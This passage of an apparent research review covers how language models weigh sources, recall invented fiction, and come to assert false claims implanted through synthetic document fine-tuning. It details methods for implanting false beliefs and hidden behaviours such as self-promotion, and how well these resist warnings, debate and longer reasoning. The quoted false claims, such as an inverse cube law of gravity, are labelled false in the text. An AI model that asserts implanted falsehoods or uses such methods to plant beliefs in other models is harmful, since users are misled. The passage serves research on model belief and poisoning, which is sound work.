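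### Style, spelling and agreement with other text

A web page's style is an imperfect sign of how reliable the page is. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models respond to style. They invented 1,000 people and gave each person two conflicting sets of five facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each person, they wrote five biographies from one set in one style and five from the other set in a different style.

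After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on both versions, researchers compared the probabilities it gave to short sentences stating each version. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Version A | Version B | Comparisons in which the model favoured A |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper style | Novel style | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel style | 61.8% |
| Newspaper style | Social media style | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
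| Newspaper style | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media style | Novel style | 50.2% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was about the same, at 64.8%, when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model was not just favouring whichever version resembled the test sentence. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

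These preferences are modest. Models still chose the novel-style version over the newspaper version about 36% of the time, so the style alone did little to keep them from accepting it. The novel-style passages were also unlike real fiction. One began "Once upon a time" and then gave an exact date and place of birth, with no plot or dialogue to mark it as a story.

Li and colleagues propose that models favour styles whose content tends to agree with the rest of the training text. To test this, they began biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers formed two groups that contradicted each other. For some of the people, they added neutral biographies that mostly supported one group. The model then also favoured that group's version of the other people, who had no neutral biographies. The preference stayed near 50% when the two groups had equal support,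 and rose as the support became more uneven.

The model could also learn a less obvious rule. In one test, all the biographies cited the same invented publication, and the model learned to favour the reliable ones, whose citations had volume numbers below 1,000.

Preferences from pretraining were easy to change. When the additional biographies supported the newspaper and novel versions equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When they supported the novel versions nine to one, the model came to prefer novels.

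When a misconception is popular, agreement among sources is a poor guide to truth, because a source that corrects the error disagrees with most of the others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could poison a model in this way. A model that discounts sources for disagreeing with the majority could become more confident in a common error than a model that ignored where claims came from.

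### Why credible names made little difference

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in synthetic document fine-tuning and found little sign of it. They had a language model edit their usual documents to change the credibility of the sources and as little else as possible. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another attributed them to believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. Models trained on the different versions accepted the implanted claims to about the same degree.

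A fourth version replaced technical terms with everyday language, which somewhat weakened belief on some tests. The drop was clearest on a test that gives the model technical descriptions of the true and false claims. A model trained on plain language may do worse on that test whatever it believes. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the researchers could not tell exactly which change caused the drop.

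Another experiment began with documents that were vague, contradicted the intended story in places, and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Making the documents more consistent and more direct about the claim greatly increased models' acceptance of it. Making them more realistic had a much smaller effect.

These results seem to conflict with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but a difference between the experiments could explain why. Their source tags had a record of being right or wrong, which the model could learn from thousands of answers. The people and institutions in the synthetic documents had no such record in the fine-tuning data, so any difference in how the model treated them had to come from what it had learned about credibility in pretraining.

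Another difference is that the model in the tag experiment read both sources and could learn to tell them apart. Each of Slocum and colleagues' models read only one version of the documents, all of which supported the same claim, so discounting them would not have helped the model predict the rest of its training text.

The amount of evidence also differed greatly. In stage 2, the Pythia model was trained on one short definition of each alias, repeated ten times. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, far more than the plausible claims needed. Even if a model gave slightly less weight to each document from an unknown institution, the total could still have been enough to make it accept the claim.

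The rewriting experiment also did not test disreputable sources, such as a satirical website or a notorious forum. It compared claims attributed to famous institutions, to unfamiliar ones and to none at all. It shows that signs of authority add little to a large, consistent body of documents, but not whether signs of unreliability would reduce acceptance.

Slocum and colleagues started their synthetic documents with a fixed string, which is a kind of source tag, but it had little effect on how deeply the model accepted the documents' claim. Even a tag that perfectly identifies a set of documents does not keep the model from accepting their content outside that context if nothing in training shows that the content is wrong.

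A model may be able to rank sources and still make poor use of the ranking. *The SMeL Test* (2025) tested models' media literacy by giving them material from different sources in the prompt. The models' behaviour implied a ranking close to the researchers' own, but they still struggled with the tasks.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions with advice from a predictor whose accuracy was stated in the prompt. Advice that is right 25% of the time on a four-option question is no better than chance and should change nothing, while advice that is never right should rule out the suggested option. Both models moved towards the suggested answer in both cases, so they failed to apply the stated accuracy. Learning a source's reliability from scattered training documents and applying it to new claims is presumably harder.

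### Junk data and domain names

The web address is a natural source tag for pretraining text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea by training models from scratch on invented biographies and estimating how many bits of knowledge each model stored. Models stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training, and about 2 bits when it appeared 1,000 times.

In one experiment, useful biographies made up one-eighth of the training text, and the rest was junk text about people drawn from a pool of 100 million. Most of these people appeared once or not at all, and the models learned almost nothing about them. Even so, the junk badly reduced the amount of useful knowledge that the models stored. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful document reversed much of this loss.

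| Appearances of each useful fact | Capacity lost to junk, no marker | Capacity lost to junk, with marker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Up to 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | Not given |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | Not given |

All the losses are relative to training without junk at 100 appearances. For example, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without junk. Junk could cut this to 5 million bits, and adding the marker would bring it back to about 50 million.

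Without any explanation of what the marker meant, the models learned during training to prioritize storing the documents that carried it. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that ordinary domain names such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect.

But the junk in this experiment was useless because its facts almost never came up again, not because they were false. When the researchers drew the junk from only 1,000 people, so that the same facts recurred constantly, it did not harm the model's ability to store useful knowledge. A hoax repeated on thousands of pages would resemble the useful biographies more than the junk, and a model that favoured frequently repeated information would store it. The marker experiment is good evidence that models can learn to prioritise sources, but the sources they prioritise need not be accurate.

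Later work put web addresses into more realistic pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training, then leaving it out for the last 10% so that the model also works without it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the benchmark results of one trained without them on 100 billion. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the domain and the rest of the address each helped on their own, but less than the full address.

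In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format, unlike addresses, made no noticeable difference to training speed. One guess is that an address lets a model learn the characteristics of a particular site in detail, whereas a score groups many sites together. The gains from addresses were in training efficiency and general benchmarks, and a model could improve on both without becoming less likely to accept a claim from an unreliable site.

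Training with source labels can also make models worse at interpreting some unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used text generated from artificial grammars, so the researchers knew which hidden properties the labels described. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from short unlabelled prompts, but caught up when the prompts were longer. If the same holds for natural language, a model that had relied on web addresses to tell satire from news could be worse at recognising two sentences of satire pasted in without their source.

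## Recalling fiction and telling it from fact

A model that keeps a novel separate from fact can describe the plot and also say that it is fictional. Famous novels make a poor test of recall because reviews, summaries and school essays repeat their plots online. If a model can describe Mr Darcy's first proposal, a researcher cannot tell whether it learned about the scene from the novel or from an essay, or how often the scene appeared in its training data. Several groups have avoided this problem by inventing material, training models on it and asking the models about it.

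Two such datasets date from 2024. Maini and colleagues made TOFU to study methods that make a model forget chosen material. Chang and colleagues made Fictional Knowledge to study how models acquire facts in pretraining, including how forgetting counteracts this. For *FictionalQA* (2025), Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues wanted invented text that looked more like web text than these two datasets do. TOFU's documents follow a fill-in-the-blank template, and many passages in Fictional Knowledge describe futuristic scenarios such as interstellar travel.

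### Training on events that never happened

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 100 events. In each prompt, they gave it a year and some random words for inspiration, and told it to avoid time travel, space travel and other science fiction themes. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a "fictsheet", a structured outline of people, places, dates and causes. It then turned the outline into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopaedia entries and two blog posts. One event is about an entrepreneur named Lila Sorvino and her AI-driven ice cream carts. Another involves a "Ring of Silence Protocol", first tried at Lake Ypsilon.

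GPT-4o also wrote five questions about each document, or 7,500 in total. The researchers removed exact duplicates and any questions that GPT-4o could answer from general knowledge, without seeing the documents. This left 3,036 questions.

They then trained open models from the Llama and Gemma families, with up to 8 billion parameters. About 5% of the texts in each training step were fiction and the rest were ordinary web pages. With 50% or 100% fiction, the models seemed to memorise the wording without first getting better at related texts. Even 5% is far more than any one invented story would contribute to real pretraining. The researchers leave open whether their documents would have any visible effect at a share of 0.0005%.

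### Memory for wording and memory for facts

The study divides recall into verbatim memory, where the model reproduces the exact words of a training text, and factual memory, where it can use the content in a new form, for example to answer a question about it.

To test verbatim memory, the researchers gave a model the start of a document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. The models almost never did before training. After repeated passes, they learned to complete the documents they were training on, and the strongest models eventually completed all of them. The models almost never completed documents held back from training, however long they trained.

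Factual memory appeared earlier. In the first few passes, the models got better at predicting both the training documents and documents held back from training. With further passes, they got worse at predicting the held-back documents but kept memorising the wording of the training documents.

A model can learn to predict a text almost perfectly without becoming equally good at answering questions about it. Models that trained only on fictsheets, which state the facts of an event plainly, soon predicted them almost perfectly but gained less on the questions than models that trained on the full documents. The training set had only 66 fictsheets, so the models saw each one many more times, and the researchers did not separate the effect of fewer texts from that of less variety. Still, the result agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li report about biographies given in one fixed wording.

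A model that can recite a hoax may still be unable to say what the hoax claimed. Recitation shows that the model has retained the text, but it is weak evidence that the model can use the content, either as fiction or as fact. Well-known stories are different because people retell them in many wordings, and this variety seems to help models remember facts.

### Learning the facts or learning the style

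In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two-thirds of the events and then asked multiple-choice questions about all of them. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Questions about | Number of questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out of training | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% |

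The model gained 13.4 percentage points on events it was trained on and 12.9 points on events it was not. This half-point difference could easily be due to chance with this many questions. Training on web pages alone produced no improvement, so the fictional documents caused the gains. But most of the gain cannot have come from learning particular facts, since the model improved almost as much on events it had not been trained on.

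Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models appear to be learning mainly "distributionally, not atomically". GPT-4o wrote all the documents and questions, so a model that had read hundreds of the documents might learn what sort of name or phrase GPT-4o tends to invent. The researchers tried to find the source of the effect by counting the words and names that the questions shared with the documents. They found no unusual overlap for the questions the model had learned to answer, so they could not say what it was relying on.

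Flaws in the multiple-choice questions could have contributed. The researchers used a small model to pick incorrect options of a similar grammatical form from the answers to other questions, but it often chose badly. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, including some that asked for a person's name, so a model could improve its score just by learning to reject it. Other questions had two defensible answers, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity".

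The models also showed some sign of learning facts, since they improved more on the questions when training included documents about every event. However, the study gives much stronger evidence that they remembered wording.

The results also cannot show whether a model keeps the fiction separate from fact or accepts it as true. The documents imitate news reports and encyclopaedia entries with no indication that the events are invented, so the model cannot learn from them that the events are fictional. The questions do not mention a story either. If a model answers that Lila Sorvino was responsible for the ice cream carts, it may be repeating something it read or stating what it treats as a fact about the world. Training also included the fiction until the end, so the results do not show how long a model would retain it afterwards.

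### Answering questions about things that do not exist

Models can do surprisingly well on questions about invented material they have never read. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families make up concepts in 17 college subjects and write multiple-choice questions about them. One question was which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". The model that wrote a question also chose its "correct" answer, and other models then tried to pick the same one. They could not rely on knowledge of the concepts, because the concepts did not exist.

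The models agreed with the question writer on 54% of the questions they answered, compared with 25% expected from guessing. For some questions, the writing model first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about its concept, then based the questions on it. Agreement on these was 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

Simple guessing strategies explain some of this. For questions written from a paragraph, the "correct" answer was often the longest option. But neither always choosing the longest option nor choosing the one with the most predictable wording would have been enough to reach 86%. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. Models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or slightly above chance, while the base version of Mistral 7B did well. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models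 agree because they were pretrained on similar text.

A correct answer about an invented subject is therefore poor evidence that a model remembers reading about it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their models before training, but the models also improved on events left out of training, which shows that the problem remained.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models could detect that the concepts were invented. In one test, they added a fifth option to each question, "the concept does not exist". In another, they showed the models the paragraphs on which the questions were based and asked whether each described a real concept. On average, the models identified paragraphs as invented much more often than they chose the fifth option. A model seems able to recognise an invented concept when asked about it directly, and still answer other questions as though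 it were real.

The gap may be smaller than this comparison suggests. The models had more text to judge in the paragraph than in the question, which may have made the invention easier to detect. Answering such a question also doesn't show that a model accepted the fiction as fact. In the main experiment, the instructions were to be concise and give the letter of the chosen option, and a student in an exam might also pick an option without believing the Zorban faith is real. Some models did object. For example, Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the questions written without a paragraph, but 87% of those written from one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

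Models can also give inconsistent answers when asked directly whether a statement is true. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked nine models about 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, misconceptions and 83 statements from fiction. They worded the question in four ways that should all get the same answer, and no model was fully consistent. In a further test, GPT-3 tended to agree both when they said they believed a statement was true and when they said they believed it was false.

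Khatun and Brown then asked four of the models for short stories in which a given statement was true. The stories about fictional statements followed one pattern. In the unicorn stories, for example, everyone knows that unicorns do not exist until somebody finds one in the jungle. None was set in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals. Khatun and Brown take this as a sign that the models lack a worldview they can alter. It could also mean that the models retained the fact that unicorns are not real while writing fiction, although they would produce the same pattern if they were only following a common plot.

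### The real-or-fictional test

A more controlled test looks at the probabilities behind a model's answer. The researchers behind *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* designed it, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gives a clear set of results. For each entity e, a named person, place or thing, the researchers take the probabilities of the next word after a line such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and compute

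p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

and average it over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. They then calculate

reality separation = mean p(e) for real entities − mean p(e) for fictional entities

A score of 1 means that the model separates the two groups perfectly, and 0 means that it does not separate them at all.

There are two sets of 24 pairs, each pair matching a fictional entity with a real one of the same kind. The fictional entities in the first set come from well-known works, such as Hogwarts, paired with Eton College, and Sherlock Holmes, paired with Arthur Conan Doyle. The second set uses names that the researchers made up, such as the mineral "orrenite", paired with olivine, and the town of "Harrowdeen", paired with Ravenglass.

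The researchers tested the original Qwen3-8B and 25 copies of it, each trained by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) on 10,000 documents about a single false claim. The SDF figures are averages over the 25 copies.

| Fictional entities | Model | Mean p, real entities | Mean p, fictional entities | Reality separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
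| Well-known fiction | After SDF | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Newly invented | After SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The original model's score on well-known fiction is good evidence of compartmenting. A model could identify "orrenite" as fictional just because the name is unfamiliar, but by that rule Sherlock Holmes, whose name appears in a vast amount of text, would seem more real than many obscure towns and minerals. The model must have learned something more specific about Holmes, which it can retrieve when asked.

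Training on unrelated false documents made the model more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real. Real entities scored about the same as before, and the separation shrank almost entirely because fictional entities moved towards "real". The "newly invented" entities were not in the SDF documents, so their lower score does not show that the model had learned false claims about them.

Well-known fiction stayed more separate from fact than newly invented entities did, partly because the model was more certain at the start that it was fictional. Training raised the odds of "real" against "fictional", calculated from the average probabilities, about 30-fold for well-known fiction and about 65-fold for newly invented entities. The odds for well-known fiction started so low that, even after this rise, the model was almost certain that Hogwarts was fictional.

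The test does not show how the model learned to classify these works. A model might learn that the Harry Potter novels are fiction from the many signs in the novels alone. It could instead learn this from other pretraining text, which includes encyclopaedia articles that describe Hogwarts as a fictional school, interviews about how J. K. Rowling invented it, and many reviews and fan discussions. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train a model on a new novel that no other text discusses, then test whether it can recall the plot and whether its answers describe the characters as real.

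Thousands of pages describe Sherlock Holmes as fictional, but a little-known novel or a forgotten hoax may have no such commentary. A high score on famous characters is therefore weak evidence that a model would recognize an obscure novel as fiction or an obscure hoax as false.

The test also covers only direct questions about an entity's status, and not tasks such as listing British boarding schools.

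### How false documents can blur the line

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* found far greater damage to models' recognition of well-known fiction. The study used SDF to give models one of four hidden behaviours, such as an unusual concern for animal welfare or a habit of promoting themselves. The documents, which included news articles, evaluation reports and company communications, described a model behaving in this way and had nothing to do with Harry Potter. Yet after training, the average probability Qwen3-14B gave to his being real rose from 1% to 55%. For the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3% to 53%.

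The researchers call this reality drift. They suspect that it arises because SDF interferes with post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. To test this, they trained on the same documents but started from the base model, recorded the resulting change in its parameters, and added that change to the finished assistant:

grafted model = post-trained model + change learned by the base model

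The table gives the reality separation for both methods, averaged over the four behaviours.

| Model and fictional entities | Original | SDF on the finished assistant | Grafted from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, well-known fiction | 0.848 | 0.386 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3-14B, made-up names | 0.874 | 0.314 | 0.697 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, well-known fiction | 0.865 | 0.503 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, made-up names | 0.780 | 0.226 | 0.661 |

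Grafting avoided much of the drift, although the models still came to treat the invented entities in the training documents as real. Both methods used the same documents, so their content cannot be the whole cause of the drift. A similar experiment with OLMo-3-32B, an open model with public checkpoints from several stages of training, supports this. Training on the documents before instruction tuning reduced the final assistant's separation between real and made-up names only from 0.721 to 0.695, while training on them at any point after instruction tuning had begun reduced it to between 0.418 and 0.487.

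It is not clear why well-known fiction drifted so much more here than in the study of single false claims. The two studies used different models, documents and lists of entities. Documents about AI behaviour may also mention many invented companies and products, which would train the model to treat unfamiliar names as real. That would not explain why Harry Potter, a familiar name, was also affected.

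A tag at the start of each training document also reduced the drift. As in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the researchers excluded the tag from the loss. For Qwen3-14B with ordinary SDF, the average probability that a well-known fictional entity was real fell from 51.7% without the tag to 25.7% with it. For made-up names, it fell from 58.8% to 27.7%. The behaviour that the documents were meant to teach also fell by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale. The tag seems to have confined some of the effects of training to text that carries it, including effects the researchers wanted.

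These results bear on ordinary novels and hoaxes because a model is trained on most of those in pretraining, before it becomes an assistant. The researchers imitated that order by training the base version of Qwen3-14B on a mixture of synthetic documents and web text, then teaching it to follow instructions. The model gave the invented entities in the documents a 94% to 95% probability of being real. For made-up names that were not in the documents, the probability was only 5 percentage points higher than in a comparison model not trained on the documents. The model had accepted the entities it was trained on as real while largely keeping its general ability to tell real names from made-up ones.

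SDF on a finished assistant therefore probably exaggerates how much false text in pretraining would weaken a model's ability to tell fact from fiction. The comparison is limited because the later training used about 200,000 examples, a small fraction of what a commercial model receives. The synthetic documents also presented their inventions as real, whereas a novel usually signals that it is fiction.

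## When training on false documents changes what a model asserts

Training on documents that present a falsehood as true can change how a model answers ordinary questions. Slocum and colleagues tested how widely such changes spread and how well they hold up when the model is challenged. They wrote 24 false claims and, in their main experiments, implanted each one in a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open assistant model.

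### Four classes of false claim

The researchers sorted the claims by how hard they expected each one would be to implant. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Class | Claims | What the model had already learned | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Basic science or history that contradicts the claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law; Western spies invented the Berlin Wall |
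| Subtle | 5 | Technical knowledge that contradicts it | Roman concrete seals its own cracks using methane from the air; young children dream only in black and white |
| Before cutoff | 5 | Reports of a recent event that went differently | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022; the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf |
| After cutoff | 5 | Nothing about the event | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed; Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS |

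The classes are rules of thumb. The claim about baking cakes at 450°F counts as egregious, as does a claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. The full cake claim is odder than the temperature alone, since it also describes professional bakers using frozen butter, a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, olive oil, vinegar and boiling water.

The researchers compared synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) with their most effective system prompt and with AlphaEdit, a method that edits a model's weights directly. AlphaEdit looks for the layer that holds an existing fact, then changes one weight matrix W in that layer by an amount ΔW, chosen so that

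(W + ΔW)k ≈ v and ΔW K₀ ≈ 0

Here k is the layer's activity for the subject (such as the best temperature for baking a cake), and v is the activity that leads to the new answer, 450°F. K₀ holds the layer's activity on 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text, so the second condition protects the model's other knowledge.

AlphaEdit works on short statements that link two things, but each implanted claim was a story several paragraphs long, so the researchers had to break the stories into single sentences. A sentence such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" does not identify the amendment, and adding the missing context makes the activity that AlphaEdit edits less distinct. AlphaEdit did poorly in nearly every test, and giving it more rewordings of each sentence did not reliably help. These results apply to implanting elaborate stories, and AlphaEdit may do better with a single fact.

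### From direct questions to rough estimates

The tests of the cake claim become less like the training documents. Some are direct questions about baking. Others are practical tasks, such as writing the smart-oven code or a web page with an example recipe, in which the model has to choose a temperature.

The other two tests are less direct. One is a question about the claim's causal implications that doesn't mention the claim itself, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. The other is an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, where oven temperature matters only because it affects how long ovens last.

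SDF and prompting both made models use the implanted claims in all three indirect tests, while AlphaEdit largely failed to. In practical tasks, belief rates were high for both methods in every class except egregious claims, which include the cake claim. The SDF results are more surprising because the models had trained on articles and textbook chapters, which looked nothing like the tasks. Models trained on English documents also had the same belief rates when asked direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

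Belief rates from different tests should not be compared directly because the scoring rules differ. On causal questions, the judge model counts an answer as true if it is consistent with the truth and mentions nothing specific to the false version. On numerical estimates, the judge labels the same kind of answer ambiguous, and the researchers drop it. If 10 of 100 answers use 450°F, 10 use 350°F and 80 give no temperature or other telling detail, the belief rate would be 10% under the first rule and 50% under the second. Comparing different methods on the same test is safer.

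Published transcripts for another claim illustrate how a falsehood enters a model's reasoning. The claim is that traders unconsciously set prices at levels that match Fibonacci ratios, a pattern supposedly discovered in 2018 by an invented researcher, Elena Marconi. The researchers asked the models to estimate the annual tuition revenue from graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology and quantitative finance. The SDF model estimated about $66 million, explaining demand for the programmes partly by the invented discovery and citing a made-up hedge fund that had supposedly profited from it. The prompted model also mentioned the discovery but estimated $23 million. The edited model ignored it and estimated $23.4 million.

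The SDF model's figure is higher mainly because the model assumed 68 students per programme, while the other two models assumed 20 and 25, and because it added $12.7 million for research partnerships. The figure therefore does not measure the strength of the model's belief. Its explanation of demand is better evidence, since the question did not mention Fibonacci ratios.

A high belief rate for false claims about events after the knowledge cutoff may reflect little change from training, because the original model often favoured the false version already. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and their false versions usually said that the event had not happened. The belief rates also leave out cases where the models declined to answer, usually because the event was too recent. On direct questions, the original model declined about half the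 time and the SDF models about a fifth of the time.

### Telling the model that it is wrong

Prompting and SDF gave similar results on the indirect tests. But when the researchers warned models about the false training and told them to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", belief rates fell substantially in prompted models and only slightly in SDF models.

In the transcripts for the Kansas claim, the prompted model wrote after the warning that the amendment had failed. This was correct, as 59% of voters had rejected it. The SDF model wrote that, "according to verified information", the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

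SDF models also typically failed to find the error in a text that repeated the false claim they were trained on, unless the claim was among the least plausible. In a confused answer, the Kansas model questioned whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

Asking the model to criticize the text substantially lowered its belief in egregious claims. In some cases, this worked better when the researchers attributed the text to another language model than when they said it was the model's own.

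In the four-turn debates with Claude 4 Sonnet, SDF models mostly kept to their claims and often defended them with details from the synthetic documents, while prompted models often gave in.

The debates may not have tested the two models equally. In the published Kansas exchange with the SDF model, the challenger argued that a narrow vote could not have had such immediate legal effects. This is a weak objection because a narrow majority can change a constitution. The challenger did not say that the amendment had failed, though in the exchange with the prompted model it did suggest that the real result was different. These are single examples, but they show that a model can maintain a claim through a debate without facing the strongest argument against it.

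SDF models also maintained their claims when the researchers pointed out conflicting facts about the world, often replying vaguely that the matter required a nuanced understanding. Adding as many as ten unrelated clauses to a question made no difference, so the training had done more than attach a fixed response to a simple question.

The researchers also tested whether the SDF models were only pretending to believe the claims. They told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It returned to the truth much more often than the SDF models did on subtle claims and events before the cutoff, which is good evidence that SDF does something different from an instruction to pretend.

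SDF models were much easier to sway with documents. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, their rates of belief in the false claims fell substantially. For most classes, though, the original model accepted a false account from the search tool about as often as SDF models accepted a true one. The models seem to defer to detailed search results whatever they learned in training, so the fall in belief rates doesn't show that SDF models had known the truth all along.

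### Longer reasoning

A model might find the contradictions in a false claim if it had longer to think. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and six claims from the first three classes. They tried four ways of lengthening its reasoning:

- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles
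- telling it to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day
- forcing an exact length, by cutting the reasoning off or preventing the model from ending it

With all four methods, the model was also told to look for contradictions and question how reliable its knowledge was. None of the methods consistently reduced its belief in the false claims. In one example, the model noted that cakes are commonly baked at 350°F, weighed that against 450°F, the false figure from its training, and chose 450°F.

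Models switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When they did switch, they usually moved towards the truth if the false claim was egregious and towards the falsehood if it was more plausible. Longer reasoning could therefore strengthen a plausible false belief.

The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens, roughly 900 words, because the model only repeated itself after that. This is short for a reasoning model. They suspect that current training gives models little practice questioning what they firmly believe, and a model with such practice might do better.

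### Similar tests on a smaller model

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used the same four classes and similar tests on its 25 SDF-trained copies of Qwen3-8B. Its stricter scoring rule counts an answer as belief only if the model acts on the claim and never names the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning.

The researchers compared these copies with a single model trained to accept whatever claim appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about false claims, putting each document's claim in the tag before the document text. On simple questions about claims not seen in training, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. A model can apparently learn a general habit of treating text in a certain position as its own knowledge.

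This model came close to SDF on causal questions and numerical estimates for most kinds of claim. SDF did better for every kind when the question assumed the truth and the model had to contradict the user. SDF also did better when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. SDF's advantage under challenge therefore appears in a second, smaller model. But like much of the earlier study, this work comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so it is not an independent replication.

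### The inverse-cube law

One of the egregious claims says that Isaac Newton discovered, and published in 1687, the law

F = Gm₁m₂/r³

The real law has r² where the false one has r³. Doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to a quarter under the real law and to an eighth under the false one.

The model trained on this claim used the cube law to solve physics problems. The claim also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. Yet when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the cube law, it identified the law as false. The model that Wang and colleagues trained had shown a similar conflict.

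This behaviour fits inconsistent acceptance better than compartmenting, with the model accepting the claim in some contexts and rejecting it in others. The model evidently kept the truth and could produce it, which is consistent with compartmenting. But an ordinary physics problem is outside the setting of the synthetic documents, and a user would want the real law there.

The pattern may depend on whether the claim is already in the model's input. To solve a problem, the model has to supply a law itself, and recent training has made the cube law the one it is most likely to use. When it reads a text that states the law, it only has to detect the conflict with everything else it has learned about gravity. Two other results fit this explanation. SDF models often rejected egregious claims when they had to choose between full accounts of both versions. Their belief in such claims also fell when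 a system prompt asserted them, although the prompt was meant to reinforce that belief.

Some evidence suggests that models do not simply store an implanted claim with a note that it is false. Slocum and colleagues asked SDF models what *false* information they had recently been trained on, and separately what *true* information. Some models mentioned the implanted claim, but about equally often in answer to each question. They seem to have mentioned it because training had made it prominent. The standard safeguards, a masked tag and added web pages, almost eliminated these mentions.

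A few further tests could separate the two explanations:

| Test | If the model compartments the claim | If its acceptance is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| A physics problem with no reference to the documents | Real law | Often the cube law |
| The same problem, set in the world of the documents | Cube law | Cube law |
| Criticising a text that states the real law, with the same warning that it contains an error | Leaves the law alone | May reject the real law too |
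| A new physics problem after the model has rejected the cube law | Real law | May return to the cube law |

The first test alone is evidence against compartmenting. The third test controls for suggestion. The request for criticism described the text as coming from a model with false beliefs, which might have led a model to reject the main claim whether or not it was false.

Tests should also include physics problems that require applying the law, not just stating it. For example, a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes 8 years to complete a circular orbit under the real inverse square law. Under an inverse cube law that left the Earth's year unchanged, it would take 16. A model that answers 8 but still states the inverse cube law has learned a formula without connecting it to the rest of astronomy. Testers should ask each question many times, because a model that wavers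 between the two laws could give conflicting answers by chance.

This kind of inconsistency may not be limited to implanted claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that how much a model's belief varies with context probably depends mostly on what the belief is about, and much less on how the model acquired it.

### What makes a false claim take hold

Models are more likely to assert a false claim when they are trained on more documents that support it. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, models had high belief rates on direct questions about subtle claims and about events before the models' knowledge cutoff. Belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

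The synthetic documents all agreed with one another, so these figures are a poor guide to how many copies of a hoax it would take to change what a model asserts during pretraining. They do suggest that a few dozen pages would have little effect on a fact the model has already learned, at least with this method.

Repeating documents can partly substitute for having more of them. The researchers kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer different documents, so the model was trained on each one more often. This instilled plausible claims about as well as before, but it was less effective for an egregious claim that code reviewers supposedly skip, by convention, any code below an "ignore below" comment. The belief rate for that claim on direct questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000.

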